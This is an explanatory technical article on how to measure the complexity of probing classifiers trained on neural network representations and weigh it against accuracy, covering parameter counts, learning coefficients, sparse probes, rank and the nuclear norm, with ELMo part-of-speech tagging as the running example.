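# How to measure the complexity of a probe, and how to trade it against accuracy

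## What a probe is and why its accuracy needs a measure of complexity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out whether those activations carry information about some property of the input. The network has already learned another task. For example, it might be a language model that has learned to predict the next word. Researchers feed it text, record the numbers that one of its layers produces, and train the probe to predict each word's grammatical category from those numbers alone. If the probe also predicts well on text it wasn't trained on, they usually conclude that the layer contains information about grammar.

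*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's review of the method, traces it back to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. The main proposals for measuring a probe's complexity came a few years later, from work on language models of 2018 to 2020. Those models are long out of date, but the measures are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends several of them for current models. It also warns that a probe's accuracy shows only what an outside classifier can decode. Finding out whether the network itself uses the information takes an intervention, such as removing the information and checking whether the output changes.

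### The running example: part-of-speech tags from ELMo

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a language model that reads each sentence both forwards and backwards. It has two layers of LSTMs, a type of network that processes words one after another. In each layer, the forward and backward passes each produce 512 numbers for every word. Together these numbers form a vector of length 1,024, which is the word's *representation* at that layer. In general, a representation is the vector of activations a network produces for an input at a given layer. ELMo's vectors depend on the whole sentence, so "plant" has one representation in "the plant closed" and another in "they plant trees".

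The representation stays *frozen* while the probe trains. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not ELMo's, so it cannot improve the probe's score by changing the network under study.

The task is to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or base-form verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set up this experiment on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations, using the first LSTM layer of ELMo. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reused the data and give its size:

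| Part of the data | Sentences | Words to tag |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 39,832 | 950,028 |
| Development | 1,700 | 40,117 |
| Test | 2,416 | 56,684 |

Researchers fit the probe's weights on the training set, use the development set to decide when to stop training, and compute the final score on the test set. Accuracy is the share of held-out words that receive the right tag. Hewitt and Liang report it on the development set and Voita and Titov on the test set, so their figures for the same probe differ slightly.

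### Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer

The simplest common choice is the linear probe. For a representation $h$ it computes

$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $A$ is a matrix with 45 rows and 1,024 columns and $b$ is a list of 45 constants. Each row of $A$ holds one weight per entry of the representation. Multiplying the weights by the entries, adding up the products and adding the constant gives the score of one tag. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With only three tags and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct tag across the training words.

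The main alternative is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which puts one or more hidden layers between the representation and the scores. With a single hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, the probe is

$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)).$$

Hewitt and Liang call it MLP-1 and give it 1,000 hidden units by default, so $W_1$ turns the 1,024 entries into 1,000 intermediate values and $W_2$ turns those into 45 scores. The function $g$, known as ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. Without $g$, the two matrices would multiply to a single matrix and the probe would be linear.

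A hidden layer lets a probe predict some tags that a linear probe cannot. For example, a tag might apply exactly when one of two entries of the representation is 1 and the other is 0. A linear score cannot be positive in those two cases and negative when the entries are equal, because its values at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ have the same sum as its values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. With two hidden units, the probe can compute $g(h_1 - h_2) + g(h_2 - h_1)$, which equals 1 when the entries differ and 0 when they match.

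A *probe family* is the set of all probes that a given choice of architecture and constraints allows. All linear probes on ELMo's 1,024 entries form one family, and all MLP-1 probes with 1,000 hidden units form another. The *capacity* of a family is the range of functions its probes can represent, whether or not training would find them. The MLP-1 family has strictly more capacity than the linear one. It can represent functions like the one above, and it can also use 90 of its hidden units, two per tag, to reproduce any linear probe, since $g(s) - g(-s) = s$ for any score $s$.

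On the tagging task, this extra capacity barely changed accuracy. Hewitt and Liang report 97.2% for the linear probe and 97.3% for MLP-1, a difference of about 40 words out of 40,117.

### Why high accuracy may belong to the probe

The probe's 97% accuracy does not by itself show what ELMo learned. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe, given enough training data, can learn any task from a *lossless encoding*, meaning a representation from which the input could in principle be recovered. If different inputs always produce different representations, then some function maps each representation back to its input. Any labelling of the inputs is also a function of the input, so chaining the two gives a function from the representation to the correct label. A rich enough probe family contains that function, or a close approximation to it, and enough examples allow training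 to find it. This argument does not depend on what the network learned, and would apply equally to a scrambled copy of the raw text.

The lossless premise is close to settled for current language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies decoder-only transformers, the design behind most of these models. It proves that, after random initialisation and any finite number of ordinary training steps, two different prompts produce different final-layer vectors at the last word with probability one. The paper also compares the vectors of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, and finds no two the same in any model tested. The theorem does not cover ELMo, which is built from LSTMs.

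The theorem does not establish that the information is easy to extract. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors in the comparison were only 0.001 apart, so a probe would need to make very fine distinctions to separate them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it as separate questions. If the text fully determines a property, a lossless encoding must contain the information about that property, so no probe is needed to show that it is present. Some researchers have argued from similar premises that there is no reason to limit probes at all, but most probing work aims to measure how accessible the information is.

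Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe could learn by itself. They assigned each distinct word a random tag, kept that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same probes to predict the tags. Because the tags were arbitrary, ELMo's training could not have organised its vectors around them. MLP-1 still reached 92.8% accuracy, against 71.2% for the linear probe. That is a difference of roughly 8,700 words, compared with 40 on the real task. Since MLP-1 can memorise this much, its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, though the experiment does not prove that MLP-1 memorised the real tags.

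Testing a probe on held-out sentences does not solve the problem. It exposes a probe that has merely stored its training sentences, but a memorised table of words and tags still works very well, because most words in a new sentence also occur in the training set. Hewitt and Liang found that the usual practice of regularising a probe until its training and test accuracies are close is not enough.

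### Why the weakest probe is no solution

The obvious remedy for the problems strong probes cause is to use the weakest probe available, and researchers largely do this. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of how current models represent directions and angles, uses linear probes because a nonlinear probe might solve the task on its own. In its preliminary experiments, nonlinear probes scored higher but led to the same conclusions. Barez and colleagues also advise using minimally expressive probes unless there is a good reason to use more expressive ones.

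Linear probes also have a mathematical justification. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) note that a network's internal coordinates are partly arbitrary. They prove that, under standard conditions, two language models with identical outputs have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map plus a shift. After any such change of coordinates, each probe in a family should therefore still have an equivalent in the same family. To keep capacity bounded, they also require the family to be a linear space of finite dimension. For a single score, the only nonzero families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes (with their constant) are the family of degree one. On ELMo's vectors, a degree-one probe has 1,025 adjustable numbers per tag, and a degree-two probe has 525,825. This makes linear probes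 a natural starting point, though the argument about coordinates concerns the last layer, and many probing studies look at earlier ones.

But judging probes by simplicity alone also gives misleading results. A *one-hot* encoding represents each word by a long list of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for that word. A linear probe on this encoding is a lookup table with one column of tag scores per word, and it does well because most words nearly always take the same tag. Yet the encoding contains no information about the surrounding sentence, so the probe has to give "plant" the same tag in "the plant closed" as in "they plant trees". In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that a researcher who cared only about simple probes would have to prefer such word-identity encodings to the representations of a trained language model, a conclusion they call nonsensical.

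A weak probe can also miss information that is present in a network's layers. Training does not generally make every property linearly readable in the middle layers, so a linear probe may miss information that a slightly more complex probe would find. Lee and colleagues cite a case where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

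Knowing that a probe is linear isn't enough to tell how simple it is, either. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right, so it memorised a good deal, even though researchers use linear probes mainly because they supposedly cannot do much by themselves. To compare two probes, or two representations, a researcher needs a numerical measure of complexity as well as accuracy.

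### What a measure of complexity can describe

The many candidates for that number do not all measure the same kind of thing. Pimentel and colleagues propose two distinctions for sorting them.

A complexity measure may describe a whole probe family or one trained probe. For example, before training, a researcher can limit the linear probe's matrix $A$ to rank 10 or less. The rank is the number of independent directions in the representation that the probe's scores depend on, and the limit applies to every probe in the family. The *nuclear norm* is the sum of a matrix's singular values and roughly measures the matrix's overall size. A researcher can calculate it for the matrix that training produced, and two probes from the same family may have very different nuclear norms.

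A measure may also concern capacity, or it may concern the preferences of training, meaning which of the available functions training tends to find. The rank limit restricts capacity, because no amount of data will produce a probe of rank 11. A penalty on the nuclear norm works differently. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(\text{tag}_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_*,$$

where the first term measures how badly the probe predicts the training tags, $\lVert A \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every matrix is still available. A large one simply has to earn its place by predicting the tags better, so training leans towards smaller matrices.

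Measures of a probe family's capacity and measures of the function a trained probe computes can give different results for the same probe. An MLP-1 probe with 1,000 hidden units belongs to a high-capacity family, but after training on part-of-speech tags it may compute a function that a linear probe could match. Tests with random labels are harder to classify. Pimentel and colleagues count them as estimates of a family's capacity, but a probe scores well on such a test only if training finds weights that memorise the labels, so the result also depends on the training procedure.

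Complexity need not lie in the probe's weights at all. Voita and Titov speak of the "amount of effort" behind a given accuracy, which can show up either as the size of the probe or as the amount of data it needs. The main measures, and what each one counts, are:

- **Parameters, hidden units and input features:** the adjustable numbers in the probe, the width of its hidden layer, or the entries of the representation it may use.
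- **Rank:** the independent directions of the representation that a linear probe reads.
- **Nuclear norm:** the sum of the singular values of a linear probe's weight matrix.
- **Memorisation:** the share of randomly assigned labels that the probe gets right.
- **Description length:** the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the cost of the probe.
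- **Training examples:** the labelled examples the probe needs to reach a given quality of prediction.

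## Counting parameters, hidden units and input features

The simplest measure of a probe's complexity is the number of weights that training can adjust. It follows from the architecture, so a researcher can work it out before training anything. Leaving out the constants, which would add less than 1% here, a linear probe that reads $d$ entries and scores $c$ labels has $dc$ weights. A hidden layer of $w$ units replaces that one matrix with two, which hold $dw$ and $wc$ weights, or $(d+c)w$ in total. A second hidden layer of the same width adds another $w^2$. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries and there are 45 tags, which gives:

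| Probe | Formula | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $dc$ | 46,080 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | $(d+c)w$ | 10,690 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | $(d+c)w$ | 1,069,000 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | $(d+c)w + w^2$ | 2,069,000 |

Among probes with one hidden layer, each hidden unit adds 1,069 weights, so ranking them by width or by parameter count gives the same order. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with 10 hidden units reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags, 0.1 points below one with 1,000. They concluded that the widths researchers commonly use, from hundreds of units up to 1,000, are larger than necessary.

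A linear probe has no hidden layer, so it can't be compared with an MLP by width. It can be compared by parameter count, but this oddly ranks any MLP with 43 or fewer hidden units as simpler than the linear probe. Neither the linear probe nor the 10-unit MLP can represent every function the other can. The MLP can represent nonlinear functions, while the linear probe can give each of its 45 scores a direction of its own. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, the 10-unit MLP also memorised more random tags than the linear probe, with less than a quarter of the weights.

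Some researchers fix the parameter count first and derive the width from it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses probes with three equally wide hidden layers and a single output. Including constants, such a probe has $2w^2 + (d+4)w + 1$ parameters, and the width $w$ is the whole number that brings this count closest to a given budget. With ELMo's 1,024 entries and a budget of 46,080, the width would be 41, giving 45,511 parameters. Two probes with the same budget can have quite different shapes, because a longer input requires narrower hidden layers.

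### Why the count is not a property of the function

A parameter count depends on how a function is written, and the same function can be written in many ways. For example, the linear probe's $45 \times 1{,}024$ matrix $A$ can be replaced with a product $LR$, where $L$ is $45 \times 1{,}000$ and $R$ is $1{,}000 \times 1{,}024$. The two factors hold 1,069,000 weights, as many as the MLP with 1,000 hidden units, but the probe still computes the same linear function because there is no ReLU between them.

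The factored probe can therefore compute only functions that the plain linear probe can also compute. It can compute all of them, because setting the first 45 rows of $R$ to $A$, the first 45 columns of $L$ to the identity matrix, and all other entries to zero reproduces the plain probe. The two probes thus have the same set of possible functions, although the factored one has 23 times as many weights. The extra 1,022,920 weights may affect which of these functions training produces.

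Even in the plain matrix $A$, 1,024 of the 46,080 weights are redundant. Adding the same list of 1,024 numbers to every row changes all 45 scores by the same amount, so the softmax gives the same probabilities.

Factoring can also make a probe smaller. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses a probe to read the state of each of the 64 squares on a game board from a network's 512-entry representations. Each square has three possible states, so an ordinary linear probe needs $192 \times 512 = 98{,}304$ weights. The paper's structured probe learns one short vector for each square, one for each state, and a shared set of weights that connects them to the representation. It has 56,582 weights, and both probes reach about 99% accuracy. Here the lower count does reflect a smaller family, because every such structured probe is a linear probe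 whose 192 rows are linear combinations of the same 104 directions.

### What a weight costs in bits

An alternative to counting weights is to measure how much information they hold. In the classical theory, each parameter adds about half the logarithm of the sample size to the description length. *Thinking about the brain* explains that $n$ examples determine each parameter only to an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so there is no point in encoding it more precisely. A parameter that could lie anywhere in a range of size 1 then has about $\sqrt{n}$ distinguishable values, and specifying one takes $\log_2 \sqrt{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits.

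The tagging data contain 950,028 training words, so each weight takes about 9.9 bits. The linear probe would take about 458,000 bits and the 10-unit MLP about 106,000. For a fixed sample size, this multiplies the parameter count by a constant, so the ranking of the probes doesn't change. But it puts the weights in the same units as a probe's errors, and the codes for probes build on this.

For the large MLP, the formula gives 10.6 million bits. That is unreasonably high, because sending all the training tags without any probe takes only $950{,}028 \times \log_2 45$, or about 5.2 million bits. The formula assumes a fixed number of parameters and a large sample, but this MLP has more weights than there are training words. The formula also assumes that different weights give different functions, which is false for the factored probe and for neural networks generally.

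### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It replaces half the parameter count with the *learning coefficient*, $\lambda$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A small $\lambda$ means that good settings fill a relatively large part of the space, so specifying one takes less precision.

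Suppose a probe has two weights, $a$ and $b$, each with its own best value, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. The good region is then a disc of radius about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, which is half the number of weights. If instead the probe uses only the product $ab$, and the best product is 1, every point on the curve $ab = 1$ is equally good. The good region is then a strip of width about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ along that curve. Within any fixed range of weights, its area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the same as for a probe with one weight.

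Products of matrices behave in the same way. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) works through a linear model with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units and 4 outputs. Its two factors have 21 weights in total, but its learning coefficient is 6, half the number of entries in the $4 \times 3$ product, rather than 10.5, half the number of weights. If the factored ELMo probe predicted its scores by ordinary regression, and the best matrix had the full rank of 45, its learning coefficient would be 23,040, half the 46,080 entries in the product, rather than 534,500, half its parameter count.

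The coefficient depends on the function to be learned as well as on the architecture. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that this makes it hard to choose a rank, because the complexity penalty depends on the true rank, which is unknown. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed measuring the coefficient around the weights that training found, so that it describes one trained network. They also gave a way to estimate it in large networks and applied it to, among others, deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, which, like the factored probe, are products of matrices.

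The estimate comes from a random walk that starts at the trained weights $w^*$. The walk favours settings with low loss and stays near its starting point. The estimate is then

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss along the walk} - \text{loss at } w^*\big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. If many directions barely affect the loss, the walk raises it only slightly and the estimate is low.

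Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected this number to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They proved that, when the model family contains the true distribution, there is a code whose extra length over the ideal one is $\lambda \log n$ to leading order. The classical figure is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, where $d$ here is the number of parameters.

They then checked whether the estimates track how far real networks can be compressed. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. For each saved copy, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Copies with a higher estimated coefficient needed more values. The relationship was nearly linear over large stretches of training, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

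This is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, and the curves look similar when Urdshals and colleagues plot compressibility against the training step instead. Compressing the models by truncating the singular value decompositions of their weight matrices gave a looser relationship, and for the largest model the curve flattened late in training. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings of the random walk and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers. They tested whole language models and no probes, so using the learning coefficient to compare probes is still a proposal, though their results make it plausible.

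### Counting the input features a probe may use

A researcher can also limit how much of the representation a probe uses. A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe that may use only $k$ of its inputs, so it has $45k$ weights on the tagging task. The inputs may be single entries of the representation, often called neurons.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell ordinary sentences from ones they had corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They first trained a probe on the activations of all layers, joined into one vector, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until the desired share of neurons remained, then trained a new probe on those neurons alone. With 0.01% of the neurons, roughly ten, the probes still worked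 well on a standard test of grammaticality. Probes trained on randomly chosen neurons also did better than guessing, but fell further behind the probes on selected neurons as the number of neurons shrank. This suggests that information about grammaticality is spread widely and that some neurons carry much more of it than others.

However, the number of neurons, $k$, depends on the coordinates. A single direction in the representation might line up with one neuron or be a mixture of all 1,024. Rotating the representation turns one case into the other without changing what a full linear probe can do. Lee and Kondor want probe families to stay the same under such changes of coordinates. By that standard, $k$ is a poor measure unless there is some reason to prefer the network's own axes.

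Many researchers now count features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a *feature*, and researchers hope it corresponds to something people can recognise. The probe then takes as input how strongly each feature is active.

The number $k$ leaves out the information needed to specify which features were chosen. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* gives $\log_2 \binom{m}{k}$ as the number of bits needed to identify $k$ items from a list of $m$. For 20 features from a dictionary of 131,072, this is about 279 bits, or 14 per feature. On a task with two classes and 4,000 training examples, the 20 weights would add only about 120 bits at the classical rate of $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 4000$ bits per weight.

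An experiment by Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how much the choice matters. They trained probes on SAE features from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B for four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, and they chose the ones most informative about the training labels. The accuracies are averages over the four tasks and five training runs of the SAE, and the selection costs follow from the formula above.

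| Probe input | Accuracy | Bits to select the features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen feature | 58.2% | 14 |
| 20 chosen features | 79.4% | 219 |
| 100 chosen features | 83.3% | 875 |
| 20 random features | 45.5% | none |
| All 4,096 entries of the representation | 86.4% | none |

The probe on the 20 chosen features and the probe on the 20 random ones have the same number of weights, but their accuracies differ by 34 points. The whole difference comes from using the labels to choose the features, so counting only weights misses most of the fitting.

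$k$ also leaves out the weights in the dictionary. Delisle and Tan's SAE has about 134 million weights in its two matrices, and the rows that compute 20 features contain 81,920 of them. A two-class linear probe on the original representation needs only 4,096. One can argue for leaving the dictionary out, since the SAE learns it without seeing the labels and can use it for any number of tasks. But then $k$ measures simplicity relative to one dictionary, and another training run can produce a different one. When Delisle and Tan retrained SAEs from different random starting points, only 44% to 68% of the features had a close match in another run.

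Dictionaries also differ in size. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports probes with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ on 113 tasks, for dictionaries of about 16,000 to 524,000 features. Specifying which five features a probe uses takes 63 bits in the smallest dictionary and 88 in the largest, even though $k = 5$ in both cases.

A researcher can also fix the accuracy and report the smallest $k$ that reaches it. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the SAE features that match a visual concept, takes the smallest $k$ whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all features, up to a limit of 64. In Delisle and Tan's experiment, with the probe on the full representation as the reference, the 95% target would be 82.1%, which 100 features reach and 20 do not. *ESSI*'s search for $k$ relies on accuracy never falling as features are added, but accuracy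 can fall. In *FailSAE* (2026), which uses SAE features to predict when vision-language models will make mistakes, accuracy on one dataset peaked at 76.8% with 300 features and was 74.5% with all 49,152.

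## Limiting the rank or the norm of a linear probe

The rank of a linear probe is the number of directions it needs in the representation. Rotating the representation can change how many neurons the probe needs, but not how many directions. The nuclear norm also depends on how heavily the probe weights each direction. Both can be calculated from the singular values of the probe's weight matrix.

### Rank and singular values

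One can write any matrix $A$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the representation, and each $u_i$ is a pattern of scores across the tags. All have length 1, the $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. For each $i$, the probe measures how far the representation extends along $v_i$, multiplies $u_i$ by that amount and by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the scores. The $\sigma_i$ are never negative and are called the *singular values*. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum.

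For example, take a probe with three tags and a representation of two entries:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A linear probe with the weight matrix diag(3, 4) has singular values 4 and 3, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 7. If the 3 shrinks to 0.001, the first entry of the input hardly affects the predictions. The nuclear norm falls to 4.001, but the rank stays at 2 until that weight is exactly zero, when it drops to 1.

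Because of this jump, gradient descent can't minimise the rank directly. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) points out that rank is neither convex nor differentiable. Researchers either fix the rank in advance and train a separate probe for each value, or penalise the nuclear norm instead.

### Capping the rank

A researcher can cap the rank of $A$ at $r$ by replacing it with a product $LR$. On the tagging task, $R$ has $r$ rows and 1,024 columns, and $L$ has 45 rows and $r$ columns. With $r = 10$, $R$ reduces the representation to 10 numbers, and $L$ then computes all 45 scores from those 10. The product can equal any 45-by-1,024 matrix of rank 10 or less, but no matrix of higher rank.

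The two factors hold $1{,}069 \times 10 = 10{,}690$ weights, the same number as an MLP with 10 hidden units, which differs from this probe only by having a ReLU between the factors. 100 of the probe's weights are redundant, because multiplying $L$ by any invertible $10 \times 10$ matrix and $R$ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged.

Hewitt and Liang tried ranks of 2, 4, 10 and 45. The rank-10 probe tagged 97.0% of words correctly, against 97.2% with their default settings, a difference of about 80 words out of 40,117. Their default was nominally rank 1,000, but as they note, a matrix with 45 rows can't have a rank above 45. The softmax lowers the useful maximum to 44, because subtracting the average row from every row leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the rows sum to zero.

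### Penalising the nuclear norm

The alternative is to add $\lambda \lVert A \rVert_*$ to the training loss, where the nuclear norm $\lVert A \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $A$. If no singular value exceeds 1, this sum is at most the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank. The nuclear norm is then the closest convex lower bound on the rank, and Pimentel and colleagues call it the tightest convex relaxation in this sense.

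Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss is half the squared distance from a best-fitting matrix with singular values 4, 3 and 0.5, and that $\lambda = 1$. The nuclear norm penalty then reduces each singular value by 1, stopping at zero, which gives 3, 2 and 0. Setting the smallest value to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.5 and raises the loss by only 0.125. The rank falls from 3 to 2 without an explicit limit. A penalty of half the sum of squared weights would instead halve the singular values to 2, 1.5 and 0.25, leaving the rank at 3. The log-loss of a real probe has no such simple solution, but the nuclear norm still tends to remove weak directions altogether.

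A rank cap limits a probe's capacity however much data there is. The norm penalty only steers training toward probes with a smaller norm, and its influence fades as the data grows, because Pimentel and colleagues add up the loss over all training words but don't scale the penalty with the amount of data.

Even a strict limit on the nuclear norm would not restrict which tags a probe can predict. Dividing all its weights and constants by 10 divides every score by 10, so the highest score stays highest and only the confidence changes. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top tag a probability of 0.67, while scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give it 0.37. A small norm therefore lowers the likelihood directly, but it lowers accuracy only indirectly, when training drops weak directions to keep more weight on the strong ones.

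To cover a range of complexities, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with different values of $\lambda$ (zero and values from $2^{-10}$ to 8) and another 50 with rank caps for every combination of language, representation and task. They then drew frontiers from the results. They expected both limits to reduce accuracy, because a linear probe with relatively few inputs and a large training set already tends to underfit.

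### The structural probe and its rank sweep

A tagging probe can use at most 44 directions because it has only 45 tags. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduces a probe without this limit. It predicts distances between words in a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "Plants need water", both nouns link to the verb, so each noun is one link from "need" and two links from the other noun.

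The probe is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows, which maps each representation to $k$ numbers. The predicted tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the absolute difference between this number and the true distance, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence.

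The rank of $B$ is at most $k$, its number of rows, and a small $k$ can make the right distances impossible even for the three-word sentence. With $k = 2$, the probe can put "plants" at $(1,0)$, "need" at $(0,0)$ and "water" at $(0,1)$. The squared distance is then exactly 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, as required. With $k = 1$, all three words lie on a line. If both nouns are at distance 1 from the verb, they are either at the same point or on opposite sides of the verb, so the squared distance between them is 0 or 4, not 2.

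To score a probe, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each test sentence by the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then measured the share of true links it contained, ignoring their direction. With no limit on the rank, the first layer of ELMo scored 77.0% and the best layer of BERT-large, a larger transformer model, scored 82.5%. Linking each word to the next scored 48.9%, and an LSTM layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings scored 59.8%. The trained models' higher scores show that the probe found something they had learned in training.

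Hewitt and Manning then varied $k$ for three models. Accuracy stopped rising at roughly the same rank in all three, around 64 or 128 dimensions, though the representations have 768 or 1,024. Hewitt and Manning found the similarity curious but did not explain it. For ELMo, the matrix $B$ has 65,536 weights at $k = 64$, compared with 1,048,576 without a limit on rank.

The plateau shows how many directions are enough for this probe, but the network might also encode the same syntactic information in the remaining directions. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the sweep left out one-hot encodings, a useful baseline that does very well with simple probes on other tasks.

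### The number of directions a property needs

Hernandez and Andreas used a rank sweep to measure how many dimensions a probe needs. They projected each representation down to $d$ dimensions and fed the result to an MLP, training the projection and the MLP together. They tried every $d$ from 1 to 32 and then 64, 128 and so on, and reported the smallest $d$ whose accuracy came within 5 points of the best. Because the projected vector goes into an MLP, the number of tags no longer limits $d$.

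Across eight layers of ELMo and BERT, probes needed between 4 and 10 dimensions to predict part-of-speech tags. When each distinct word had a random tag instead, they needed between 26 and 256. On the first layer of ELMo, the figures were 5 and 256. The larger figures are rough because no value between 128 and 256 was tested, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that these networks represent parts of speech far more compactly than arbitrary facts about words.

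The gap disappeared on another task, finding the word that each word depends on, where the real version needed 11 to 21 dimensions and the random version needed 7 to 23. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that the random version was too easy because it had only three possible labels. A low required rank does not by itself show that the network has learned a property.

The 5-point tolerance also affects the comparison, because Hewitt and Manning used a stricter standard: the point where accuracy stops improving at all. The gap between their 64 or 128 dimensions and these smaller numbers therefore doesn't show that tree distances need ten times as many dimensions. The probes also differ, since an MLP can do more with each dimension than a linear probe can, and Hernandez and Andreas found slightly worse results with linear probes.

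Another of their experiments shows that a probe needs far fewer dimensions when they can point in any direction than when each must be a single neuron. Starting from a trained 10-dimensional projection, they switched off neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. To stay within 5 points of the best accuracy, they had to keep more than half of the neurons. They did not retrain the probe after each removal, so this probably overstates the number needed, though the overstatement would have to be very large to explain the difference between hundreds of neurons and 10 dimensions.

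### Two classes, rescaled inputs and changed coordinates

Rank can't distinguish between linear probes for a two-class task. A softmax probe for such a task has two rows of weights, but only the difference between them, $v$, affects the probabilities. Replacing the rows with $v/2$ and $-v/2$ therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives a matrix of rank 1. Every two-class linear probe uses a single direction, however subtle the property it detects, so there is no range of ranks to compare. The nuclear norm still varies, but it only measures the length of $v$, because the matrix has one nonzero singular value, equal to that length divided by $\sqrt 2$. Hernandez and Andreas's method also still works, because the MLP may need several dimensions to separate two classes.

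The nuclear norm has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of the representations. Multiplying every representation by 10 and dividing the probe's weights by 10 leaves the scores unchanged, but it reduces the nuclear norm of the example matrix above from 7 to 0.7. The information and its accessibility are the same as before. The rescaling also changes the effect of a fixed $\lambda$, since training on the larger vectors with penalty $\lambda$ is equivalent to training on the original ones with $\lambda/10$.

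More generally, suppose an invertible matrix $M$ turns each representation $h$ into $Mh$. The probe $AM^{-1}$ then gives the same scores as $A$, because $AM^{-1}Mh = Ah$. Multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes the rank, so the required rank stays the same. The singular values generally change, unless $M$ is a rotation. For example, if $M$ stretches only the first entry by 10, the 3 in the example matrix becomes 0.3, and the nuclear norm falls from 7 to 4.3.

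| Change to the representation | Neurons needed | Rank needed | Nuclear norm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by 10 | same | same | one tenth |
| Rotate | may change | same | same |
| Any other invertible linear map | may change | same | may change |

So rank is the only one of these three measures that meets Lee and Kondor's requirement that a change of coordinates make no difference. Rank-limited probes don't meet their other requirement, that the family be a linear space, because the sum of two rank-10 matrices can have rank 20. The table also describes the best available probe. Gradient descent may end up further from that probe when the inputs are badly scaled, so measured accuracies at a given rank can still shift a little.

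### When norms need standardised inputs

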